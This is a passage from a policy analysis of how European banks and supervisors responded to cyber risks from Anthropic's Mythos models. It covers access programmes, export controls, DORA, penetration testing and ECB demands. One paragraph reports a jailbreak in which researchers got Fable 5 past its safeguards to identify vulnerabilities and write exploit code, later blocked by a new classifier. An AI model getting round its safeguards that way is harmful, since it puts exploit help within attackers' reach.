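Banks without Mythos still had other defensive tools. Before the August change, Claude Security ran on Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, and CyberScoop reports that customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Restricting Mythos made sense for a few months, while it was clearly ahead of other models and the largest software makers were repairing their products. The case for excluding big European banks was weak even then, because they could have met the same security conditions as JPMorganChase.

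### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against hacking requests (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for organisations that already used Mythos Preview, including Glasswing members.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching off both models for every customer, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately. The order did not affect its other models.

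The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

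If that is right, the order did not keep anything dangerous out of foreign hands. The evidence comes from the company that wanted the order lifted, but anyone could repeat the test on other developers' models. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the decision had not followed a transparent process set out in law.

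The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also refused more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

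Glasswing's foreign members had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than the first American ones. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the remaining members, both American and international. Even a European bank with a valid contract and excellent security could not have sped this up.

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

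The June order showed that the US government can withdraw access to an American model in an evening, a risk the Bank of Spain did not seem to consider when it asked for access. A bank should therefore not build its defences around a single American model. It needs a second tool that it has already tested, just as it needs a second way to send payments.

### Applying for Mythos

Anthropic released its next pair of models on 1 September, with Fable 5.1 for everybody and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October it replaced invitations with applications. Security teams can now apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which covers Mythos 5.1, the later Mythos 5.2 and some of the company's other models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access:

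| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as interbank transfer infrastructure |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
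| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

For Defense Access, an organisation must verify its identity and confirm that staff log in with more than a password. At least every seven days, it must also replace the digital keys its programs use to reach the model. Red Team Access, for people who test systems by attacking them, also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of the team's skill. Anthropic keeps users' data to watch for misuse, with some exceptions, and can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

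These conditions address part of the argument for restricting access, because as the permitted work becomes more dangerous, fewer people may do it and applicants have to prove more. They also suit most banks, since Anthropic considers Defense Access sufficient for most operators of critical infrastructure. A company that tests banks' security needs separate approval to work on behalf of customers.

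Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every new application for that level together with the US government, which therefore has a say in whether a European payment operator can use Mythos to test its most sensitive systems.

The price has also fallen. Anthropic lists *Claude Mythos 5.2* at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what it planned to charge for Mythos Preview after the free credits.

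The new programme largely meets the Bank of Spain's request for access. Its published criteria cover an applicant's identity, security and work, and a Spanish bank should be able to satisfy them. But the programme came almost five months after the Bank of Spain's report and about two months after GLM-5.3 was released, so criminals could download a capable model before most European banks could apply for a better one.

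Anthropic and its competitors still decide who gets access to their defensive models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that selective access had given AI companies a new kind of power over the security industry. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such security work. That arrangement would be closer to the global mechanism the Bank of Spain wanted.

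### What other authorities asked for

The strongest demands for access came from countries whose banks did not have it. Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain reported that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have Mythos, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. Ahead of a meeting of euro area finance ministers on 4 May, ten days before the Bank of Spain's report, Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, called for a European response. The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) quotes him as saying that Europe had to ensure "our companies have access to these models".

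The European Commission was already talking to Anthropic. According to Agence Europe, Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said after the same meeting that the talks included possible access for European companies, particularly banks, to tests of their cyber resilience. Basteiro reports in *Spain says EU talks with Anthropic over Mythos concerns are stalled* that Cuerpo told reporters there had been little progress by 22 May. The Bank of Spain was therefore supporting a position its government had already taken.

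Its governor, José Luis Escrivá, had a different emphasis in Tarragona on 9 May, when he said that recent advances in AI "force us to reassess the robustness of our financial infrastructure and our cybersecurity". The remarks reported in PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* (2026) concern testing and strengthening existing systems and do not include a call for access. The article's title refers to his seat on the ECB's Governing Council.

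The ECB mainly pressed banks to strengthen their own defences. Frank Elderson, of its supervisory board, said in May that the lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" and made it even more important for banks to act immediately, according to Rodríguez Fernández. In the week of 25 May, the ECB called in the banks it supervises, although it had no access to Mythos itself, as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) points out. In July it demanded written plans from the banks.

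The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also focused on defences. PYMNTS reports that the office's spring risk review recommended prompt patching, logins that require more than a password, and the use of AI to counter attacks. Several of the largest American banks already had Mythos, so the office had less reason to ask for it.

The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, was among the first to warn about Mythos. According to Rodríguez Fernández, he said in a speech at Columbia University in mid-April that the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". A British group that works on the financial sector's resilience put the model on its agenda within two weeks. Bailey's main contribution was to take the subject to the FSB, which he chairs.

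By mid-May, several Asia-Pacific authorities, including Australia's securities regulator, had made public statements or called in bank executives. The clearest development for Italy and India was Glasswing's June expansion, which reportedly added organisations from both countries.

Elderson's position is more useful to a bank, because a bank can patch software, divide its networks and test its backups without anyone's permission. But this does not refute the case for access, because a bank can do all three and still not know about a flaw in its own payment software that a model could find overnight.

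### The Financial Stability Board

The Bank of Spain proposed the FSB as a forum for coordination on 14 May, and four days later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB. According to a Reuters account carried by KSL, *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, Bailey had asked the company to brief finance ministries and central banks on Mythos and the weaknesses it had identified in the global financial system. Bailey had been warning about the model for a month, so the Bank of Spain's proposal was in line with his plans but probably did not prompt them.

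The FSB brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including Spain, which makes it a good place to share information with countries that lack an AI developer or a large testing institute. Central banks can learn from a briefing what kinds of flaws exist, but a briefing does not give banks enough information to repair their systems.

On 1 June the FSB's members discussed the new models in London. The FSB (2026) warned that the models might sharply increase cyber risks and that patching could "add to problems if rushed or poorly executed". The warning about patching is a useful addition to Box 5.3, in which the Bank of Spain recommended faster repairs. If 30 banks rush to install the same faulty patch in the same week, they could cause a smaller version of the CrowdStrike outage.

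The members also approved a report on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The FSB opened it for public comment in June and planned to deliver the final version to the G20, the group of major economies, in October. Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank, who led the work, described the report in RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026) as a guide to adopting AI responsibly. The report addresses banks' own use of AI rather than attacks on banks that use AI.

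Bailey addressed the threat from attackers in a two-page letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, which the FSB published on 31 August. He wrote that advanced AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). The Bank of Spain makes a very similar argument. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes another line, that the risks "will not respect national borders", which would also fit in Box 5.3.

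The letter asked governments to support the safe and responsible release of models as a priority, and asked financial firms to make sure they and their critical suppliers could recover from attacks. In its press release, the FSB (2026) added that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". The main difficulty is that the FSB's members supervise banks and markets, and few have any authority over AI companies. The FSB can recommend that developers test their models with foreign authorities, but it cannot require them to.

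Rodríguez Fernández proposes more concrete recommendations for the FSB to make. Authorities would designate critical AI suppliers, as the EU already does for other technology companies under DORA. Independent national institutes would test any advanced model before its developer could offer it to systemically important banks. There would also be an agreed procedure for reporting flaws that AI finds in financial infrastructure. This procedure would fill the largest gap, because a briefing arranged at one governor's request does not settle who should hear first about a flaw in a payment system, or how long they have to repair it before others find out.

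Model testing and information sharing have so far developed mainly at the national level. At the end of June, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security. It also agreed to take part in a US clearinghouse for information on vulnerabilities. Britain's AISI has tested several of Anthropic's models. These arrangements help security in the US and Britain, but the asymmetry the Bank of Spain complained about remains, since Spain has to rely on what American and British officials choose to pass on.

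### Digital sovereignty and European capabilities

Box 5.3 mentions "digital sovereignty" without defining it. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the related idea of sovereign AI, which is that a country should control the models, computers and data it depends on so that a foreign government cannot restrict or withdraw them. For banks, this would mean that Europe could still find and repair flaws in its financial system if the US government repeated its order of 12 June.

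Europe is a long way from that. According to EU figures cited by Nolan, the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. France's Mistral is the EU's most credible developer of advanced models, but in June its models were behind the American ones.

On 3 June, nine days before the export order, the European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package. Its two main proposals are a second Chips Act, for semiconductors, and a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity over the next five to seven years. The package would involve about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not yet confirmed where the money would come from.

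The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called it "very feeble". Only about 10% of the cloud contracts it covers would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Data centres that open in 2032 will also be too late, because the Bank of Spain expected the AI threat to develop within one to three years.

Some alternatives would be quicker. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, would rather Europe develop smaller, more efficient models than try to match the American ones. Her approach may suit cyber defence, though less so if attackers had a better model. A cheaper model that a bank can run repeatedly on all its code might be more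 useful than a slightly better one it can afford to run only once.

European banks and authorities can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, an option that hardly existed when the Bank of Spain wrote Box 5.3. No government can switch off a copy they already have. One such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about as good at attacking simulated networks as the model Washington withdrew in June. Using it would free them from American export decisions, but they would still depend on Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models and could stop publishing new ones. A bank would have to keep such a model away from its live systems until it had tested it thoroughly. It would also need its own powerful computers, because renting them from an American cloud company would make it dependent on the United States again.

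## Whether existing rules and bank defences are enough

EU law already required European banks to improve their defences, and they could start without Mythos. In Box 5.3, the Banco de España called the existing rules "conceptually sound", but thought they were designed for slower attackers who did more of the work by hand. Sound rules can still fail if they give banks too much time or if banks do not follow them. A few of the current time limits are generous, but the evidence since May points more to banks not following the rules.

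### What DORA requires

According to the FSB's *Peer Review of Spain* (2025), DORA is meant to ensure that financial firms can withstand, respond to and recover from technology failures and attacks.

To manage technology risk, a bank must know which systems it has, protect them, watch for intruders and be able to restore its services. Its board is responsible for all of this. The detailed rules that accompany DORA require a bank to scan the systems behind its critical services for known flaws at least once a week. The bank must also set deadlines for installing patches, but it can decide how long they are.

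The weekly scan is an example of what the Bank of Spain meant by older assumptions. If a flaw becomes public just after a scan, the bank may not notice it for almost seven days, while Mythos needed about half a day to build eight exploits from Firefox patches. But weekly scanning is only the minimum, and a bank can scan daily and shorten its own deadlines without any change in the law.

A bank must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one within a month. These reports help supervisors warn other banks, but if attackers hit many banks in one night, the warning may come too late. Firms can also report a serious threat voluntarily before it has done any harm.

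EU authorities published their first annual overview of these reports in June. It counts 3,383 major incidents, about 10% of them cyber incidents (Sikder, 2026, *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread*). Ordinary failures are therefore still much more common than attacks. A bank that can recover quickly from a failed update is also better prepared for an intruder. The figures are too early to show much effect from models like Mythos.

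Banks must test the systems behind their critical services every year. Methods include vulnerability scans, source code reviews, physical security checks and scenario-based exercises. The most important institutions must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which hired experts imitate real attackers.

A bank must keep a register of its contracts with outside technology providers, secure the right to inspect the important ones and plan how it would stop using them. EU authorities also designate some providers as critical and oversee them directly. The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

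The authorities can inspect a critical supplier and fine it for withholding information, but they cannot force it to follow their recommendations. As a last resort, supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier, though this is hard to do when half a country's banks depend on it for cloud services.

DORA also does not regulate the volunteers who maintain much open-source software, or criminals who download GLM-5.3. It can only make banks better prepared for what either group does.

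### How a threat-led penetration test works

An ordinary penetration test might check one website for a week, with the security staff fully aware of it. A threat-led test goes after the bank's live systems for months, and almost nobody at the bank knows about it. It has four stages:

1. *Preparation.* The authority tells the bank to run a test. The bank forms a small control team, which keeps the test secret, chooses the critical services to attack and hires the testers. The authority must approve the scope.
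2. *Threat intelligence.* An outside company studies who is likely to attack this particular bank and what methods they use. The control team picks at least three scenarios from its proposals, such as a criminal group that wants to send fraudulent payments.
3. *The attack.* The testers, or red team, try to carry out the scenarios over at least 12 weeks. The bank's defenders, or blue team, have to detect and stop them without knowing that it is a test. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can help, for example by giving it an ordinary employee's account, so that the bank still learns how its inner defences perform.
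4. *Closure.* Both teams write reports and go through the attack together. The bank then draws up a plan to repair the weaknesses, and the authority certifies that the test met the requirements.

The largest banks must use outside testers, and the test normally takes place at least every three years.

The Bank of Spain thought it essential that testers be able to imitate attackers who use models such as Mythos. A bank that detects a human red team after four days may think it is safe, but an attacker with a capable model might finish in one day. The test would not have shown whether the bank could respond to an attack that fast.

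The scenarios normally come from what real attackers have already done, which would favour older, slower methods. But the rules let the control team base one scenario on a threat that has not yet appeared, and an attacker with Mythos is an obvious candidate.

Getting the tools was harder, and in May a testing company in Madrid could not get Mythos. Since October the company has been able to apply to Anthropic to use Mythos on clients' systems, and it can also download an open-weight model. The control team must still decide how far to trust such a tool on live systems. A human tester can stop on noticing that a payment server is slowing down, but a model running many attempts in parallel may crash the server first. The testers need firm limits on what the model can reach and a quick way to shut it off.

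Three years is also a long time between tests, because at the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would double seven times in that period. DORA allows supervisors to order more frequent tests, but each one takes up scarce specialists for most of a year, so banks would do better to run smaller exercises between them.

A threat-led test usually examines one bank, while the Bank of Spain's systemic scenario involves several at once. But DORA lets banks that share a supplier test it together, which comes closer to that scenario.

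### The advice to lenders

The Banco de España recommended several improvements, which work at different points in an attack:

| Measure | What it hinders | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control before release | Finding a flaw to exploit | Later releases and more work for developers |
| Faster repair | Exploiting a flaw after its patch is public | More testing and more interruptions |
| Better monitoring | Moving around unnoticed after breaking in | Analysts' time, much of it spent on false alarms |
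| Stricter access control | Using a stolen account or gaining wider rights | Inconvenience and slower work in emergencies |
| Segmented systems | Reaching other systems from the first one | Redesigning networks, especially old ones |
| Quicker decisions | Continuing the attack after detection | More mistakes, including needless shutdowns |

Quality control is the only one of these defences that removes a flaw before anyone can exploit it. It works best for programs the bank writes itself. For bought software, the bank can ask for evidence of testing and run its own tests before installation, but a small savings bank has little influence over a supplier such as Microsoft.

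As the worked patching example showed, patching faster may not reduce a bank's exposure until it reaches a certain speed, but it adds testing work immediately. If a team needs three days to test each round of patches, moving from monthly to weekly rounds raises its testing from 36 to 156 days a year. The bank must then hire people, automate the tests or accept more risk that a patch stops a payment system.

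Monitoring is expensive because attacks are rare among the many events a bank has to check. If a bank's tools check 10 million events a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000, they produce 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, those alarms would occupy about 21 full-time analysts. AI can sort the alarms first, but it may dismiss a real attack. How well monitoring works against Mythos is uncertain, because the networks in AISI's first tests had no active defenders.

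Access control limits what each employee and program may do. It is very effective against stolen passwords, but less so against exploits that give an attacker full control of a machine, because the attacker can then override the permissions on it. Mythos has written such exploits for both Linux and Windows.

Segmentation helps in this situation. If a bank has 2,000 computers on one open network, an intruder on any of them can try to attack the other 1,999. If the bank divides them into 40 groups of 50, the intruder can directly reach only 49 and has to get through a guarded connection to go further. This works against flaws nobody knows about, so it is probably the most valuable item on the list for the period before a patch exists. But payments, customer records and accounts have to exchange data, and every connection the bank allows is a possible route for the intruder.

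Quicker decisions matter most once the bank has detected a possible attack. Somebody must be able to disconnect a payment system at any hour without waiting for a committee. If that person is wrong, the bank will have caused an unnecessary outage. It can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which systems staff may disconnect, what evidence they need, and who can overrule them.

The Bank of Spain did not rank these measures or estimate what they would cost, but it cited research suggesting that supervisors who set minimum standards can encourage banks to invest in security. A bank has reason to spend too little on its own, because other banks bear part of the damage if it fails.

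### The FSB's review of Spain

The FSB published a review of Spain's defences on 18 November 2025, before Mythos was publicly known. Officials from Australia, France, India and Türkiye studied how the Spanish authorities supervise cyber resilience at smaller banks, insurers and market infrastructure. The review leaves out Santander and the other banks the ECB supervises, so it doesn't show whether they are well defended.

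The FSB judged the Bank of Spain's supervision of smaller banks to be mature and well staffed. A team of 17 follows the individual banks, and another team of 19 provides cyber expertise. The insurance and securities supervisors were less advanced. The securities supervisor had not yet started on-site inspections for cyber resilience, and the insurance supervisor had put a technology team with no supervisory experience in charge.

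It made four main recommendations:

1. The authorities should consider combining their intelligence into one picture of the threats to the financial sector and sharing it with firms.
2. They should learn from each other's supervision, and the Bank of Spain should help smaller banks prepare for advanced testing.
3. They should use the contract registers that DORA requires to find suppliers that are critical for Spain, even if they are not critical for the EU.
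4. Spain should consider a single channel for reporting incidents, and should write and rehearse plans for a cyber crisis.

Conditions in Spain support the third recommendation. Two technology companies, each owned by a large cooperative bank, together provide infrastructure, security operations and core banking services to 70% of the country's smaller banks. A failure at either company could bring down many of these banks at once, as in the example of ten banks with one product. But a company that serves small Spanish lenders may never be large enough for the EU's list of critical suppliers. The Bank of Spain does inspect both companies, because it closely supervises their owners.

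The fourth recommendation matters most for fast attacks. Each authority had its own reporting procedure, so a firm under attack might have to notify several of them separately. The reviewers also found no national playbook for what each authority should do in a crisis. These gaps do more harm when attacks are faster, because officials have less time to work out which authority is responsible.

When the FSB did its review, only large banks had undergone the advanced tests, Spain's version of threat-led testing. The Bank of Spain thought the cost and expertise required could be too much for small banks. The International Monetary Fund had suggested a lighter version, which the Bank of Spain considered a longer-term aim. Leaving small banks out was reasonable while sophisticated attacks needed scarce experts, who would rather target a large bank such as Santander, but it is less so if a model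 makes small banks easy to attack too.

Spain has already gone further than DORA once. After a short outage at a payment processor in November 2023, the government extended DORA's obligations on managing technology to payment processors and other companies that the EU law did not cover. The existing rules can therefore be extended to fill gaps, although in this case the government acted only after an outage.

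Box 5.3 does not mention the review. Its conclusion that the framework is sound would have been more useful alongside the FSB's list of what Spain had not yet put in place under that framework.

### What the ECB demanded in July

The ECB put the Bank of Spain's main idea into practice on 7 July, when Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks the ECB directly supervises. There are 110 of these banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Buch called AI a long-term shift in the threat that did not depend on any single tool. She wrote that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of risks that were not entirely new.

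*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. In the short term, banks were to concentrate on patching faster and in larger volumes, detecting intruders, and checking whether their suppliers could keep up. They were to start with systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Longer-term work included replacing old technology and improving recovery.

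Much of this matches Box 5.3, but the letter is more specific. The Bank of Spain advised segmentation in a few words, whereas Buch told banks to assume that attackers will get through the outer defences, possibly with a zero-day exploit. She suggested rehearsing for fast, high-volume attacks, and she wanted boards to check whether their banks had enough staff and money to patch more often. She also said that contracts with suppliers should allow urgent repairs.

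To give banks time for the extra work, the ECB also moved the deadline for its annual technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider postponing inspections case by case. The same specialists often answer the ECB's questions and repair the banks' systems, so the extra time may help more than another recommendation would.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches over the EU's financial system as a whole, also adopted a formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June and published it on the day of Buch's letter. In its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), it reported that it had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The ESRB chose a warning over a recommendation,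 which would have obliged the recipients to act or explain why they had not.

The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets, supported the warning the same day. The ESAs (2026) called DORA and the AI Act a solid foundation but worried that the speed and scale of the new tools could undermine firms' resilience. At the end of July they followed up with the *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), which sets out measures that firms "may implement".

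All of this stayed within existing rules, as the Bank of Spain had advised. Buch relied on DORA, whose requirements she called "highly relevant and valid". The ECB went further than Box 5.3 in one respect, by turning general advice into an individual plan for each bank, with a deadline that the bank's supervisors would monitor. For a bank that had put off its repairs, this probably mattered more than a new law, which would have taken years.

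### Priorities and results in November

In Box 5.3, the Bank of Spain cited the ECB's supervisory priorities as a strength of the existing framework. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) already listed operational resilience and technology as the second of two priorities, after resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks. *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), published on 19 November, kept both.

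The ECB has kept the same two headings but changed the detail, which suggests it does not think the old framework has failed. According to the summary in its *Priorities & risks*, banks should now strengthen their resilience to "technology-driven risks", and those with serious unresolved shortcomings will have to fix them faster.

The ECB has not yet shown whether the July letter worked. Its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers on 9 November, reported that the ECB was still assessing the action plans and intended to share good practices with the industry. The plans only state what banks intend to do, so it will take another round of tests to show whether banks patch faster.

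There is better evidence on the current state of banks' defences. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported on 20 November that the ECB's annual examination found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The 92% counts every bank with at least one deficiency, so it does not show how serious the weaknesses are, but the poor scores suggest that many are more serious than missing paperwork.

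In July, Buch told banks to promptly address weaknesses found by earlier inspections and the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. Some banks therefore still had known problems that predated Mythos. Updating the assumptions in a test scenario will do little for a bank that has not fixed the problems the last test found.

The fourth step of the Bank of Spain's argument therefore holds up as a judgement about the rules, but it would be too generous if applied to the banks' defences. Box 5.3 discusses the rules much more than how well banks comply with them.

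### The transparency index

The Bank of Spain based its complaint about AI developers' secrecy on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they have made public, with one point for each "yes". The questions cover how the developer built its model (including the data and computing power it used), what the model can do, what risks it carries, and how people use it after release.

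The bank compared the 2024 average with the one in the edition of December 2025, but the researchers did not score the same companies both times:

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in both editions | 55 | 49 |
| Five only in 2024 | 63 | – |
| Four only in 2025 | – | 22 |
| All | 58 | 41 |

Most of the 17-point drop happened because fairly open developers left the index and secretive ones joined. The nine companies in both editions lost only six points on average. The five that left included BigCode, an open research project that had scored 85. The newcomers were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI.

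The researchers also changed many of the questions, partly to set a higher standard. A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing any information, so even the six-point fall may not mean that companies disclosed less.

Some large developers probably became less open, since a changed questionnaire is unlikely to explain all of Meta's fall from 60 to 31 or Mistral's from 55 to 18. Seven of the nine firms scored lower, including Anthropic, which slipped from 51 to 46, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. The Banco de España was right that the industry discloses too little, but the 17-point drop greatly overstates how much the same firms changed.

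The index is also little help to the bank in checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos. It came out four months before the model and gives every question equal weight, so a point for disclosing energy use counts as much as one for explaining a dangerous ability. A developer could answer all 100 questions and still be wrong about how well its model attacks networks, so supervisors need outside tests such as AISI's to check that ability.

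### What the AI Act covers

The bank added that delays in implementing the EU's AI Act were "not helping" to raise standards of transparency. It did not say which delays it meant, and the Act has separate timetables for different kinds of AI.

The duties most relevant to Mythos are those for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. They have applied since August 2025. A developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the Act, these duties were enforceable only from August 2026, so in May the Commission could not yet fine a developer for ignoring them.

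An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a category defined by use that includes systems that decide whether somebody gets a loan. The duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The delay gives a Spanish bank more time to document its credit-scoring system, but Anthropic must still meet its duties for Mythos.

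Even full compliance might not give the Bank of Spain the information it wanted, because developers give much of the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request and do not have to publish it. Unpublished documentation would also not raise their scores on the transparency index. The Act's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that the Bank of Spain described as American, so it is doubtful that these duties covered the model when the bank wrote about it.

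## How urgent the bank judged the threat to be

In Box 5.3, the Bank of Spain rated the probability of the AI risk as high, with a time frame of one to three years, but found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat. These statements are compatible because they are about different events.

### What the bank rated as likely

The high rating comes from the "Probability of materialising" row of the figure in which the Banco de España compared AI with quantum computing. The bank did not specify what would materialise. The only effect the figure lists for AI is that it could speed up and automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws, while also improving defences. The bank based its rating on how easily and quickly people could adopt the tools.

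That is a good reason to expect many people to use them. But the rating does not imply a high probability of a financial crisis, because the same reason does not make it likely that several large banks will be unable to make payments for days.

The estimate of one to three years appears in a row called "Additional development periods", so it describes how much longer the technology needs to develop, not when a bank will be attacked. The technology developed faster than estimated. In August, three months after the bank's report, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model that builds working exploits and that anybody could download.

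The bank's reassurance covered only near-term, systemic threats, so it did not rule out an attack that ruins one savings bank or a systemic attack in 2028. Finding no evidence of a threat is also weaker than finding that there is no threat, especially since the bank believed that nobody had fully tested Mythos.

### From attempted attacks to systemic damage

AI can cause many more attacks without causing many more successful ones, and most successful attacks do not endanger the financial system. For example, an imaginary banking system might face 1,000 serious attacks a year. At first, 1% of them succeed, and one in 500 of the successful attacks grows into a systemic event.

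| | Before AI | Three times as many attempts | Three times as many attempts, better defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Chance of a systemic event in the year | 2% | 6% | 3% |

In the second case, the chance of a systemic event triples. That is a serious deterioration, but 94% of years would still pass without one. The first year would probably bring far more attacks but no crisis. Better defences that halved the attacks' success rate would undo three quarters of the increase in systemic risk.

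The example treats the successful attacks as unrelated, so it understates the danger from a flaw in a product that many banks share.

The Banco de España's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains in its chapter on risks that economic projections for monetary policy need to focus on the most likely developments, while work on financial stability also has to consider unlikely but plausible scenarios. For the war in the Middle East, the bank chose two such scenarios, with oil at $145 and $220 a barrel, and calculated how each would affect banks' solvency. It found that Spanish banks would be considerably resilient to both.

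The bank published no similar calculation for AI attacks. It could have estimated, for example, how much money other banks would need if three banks lost their payment systems for five days. Without such an estimate, a bank's board cannot tell from the word "high" how much to spend on preparing.

### Where the risk stood in the report

The bank sorted the risks into four groups and discussed them in this order:

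1. Geopolitical risks, above all the war in the Middle East.
2. Financial market risks, such as a sudden fall in share prices.
3. Other macroeconomic risks, including a drop in tourism, weak public finances and house prices.
4. Emerging risks, which are cyber and other technology risks, crypto-assets and climate change.

The bank said that the third group would have less impact than the first two. It made no such comparison for the emerging risks, so listing them last does not prove that it considered them the smallest. The word "emerging" suggests that the bank grouped them because they are new or changing.

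The Bank of Spain called cyber and technology risks a "structural but evolving challenge" and wanted banks to commit stable resources to managing them, even during a crisis or when profits fall. This is useful advice for a bank worried about the war, since it would be tempted to take money from its security team to cover losses elsewhere.

The risk groups also overlap. The bank thought geopolitical tension might make cyber incidents more frequent and more severe, and that a conflict could physically damage communication or computing centres. If a hostile state used AI to attack a Spanish payment system, that would be both a geopolitical risk and an emerging one. Ranking cyber risk low as a separate category therefore understates how much of the danger from a war might come from attacks on computer systems.

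### The survey of risk officers and analysts

The bank has also surveyed outsiders every six months since spring 2025 about the risks they see. In the latest round, in February 2026, it asked market analysts and chief risk officers, the executives responsible for managing a bank's risks, to name the three main risks to Spain's financial stability over the next two years. It also asked whether each risk had become more or less intense in the previous six months. Box 5.1, *External information on financial stability risks and vulnerabilities* (Banco de España, 2026), reports the results.

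Geopolitical risk was the most common answer by a wide margin. A sharp fall in asset prices, weak economic growth and high public debt came next, with almost equal shares. Inflation and monetary policy followed, and then cyber risks, especially those linked to geopolitical conflicts.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, roughly two months later, so the respondents could not have considered it. The survey also went out before the war in the Middle East began. The bank held more meetings with geopolitical experts in March and April to cover the war, and Box 5.1 mentions no similar meetings about Mythos. But Pérez Cid told reporters in May that the bank had discussed the new models with Spanish lenders.

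Even without this timing problem, the survey would have been a poor measure of concern about cyber risk, because each respondent could name only three risks. If all of them had ranked cyber risk fourth, it would have scored zero. The bank also warned readers not to interpret the answers as its own analysis.

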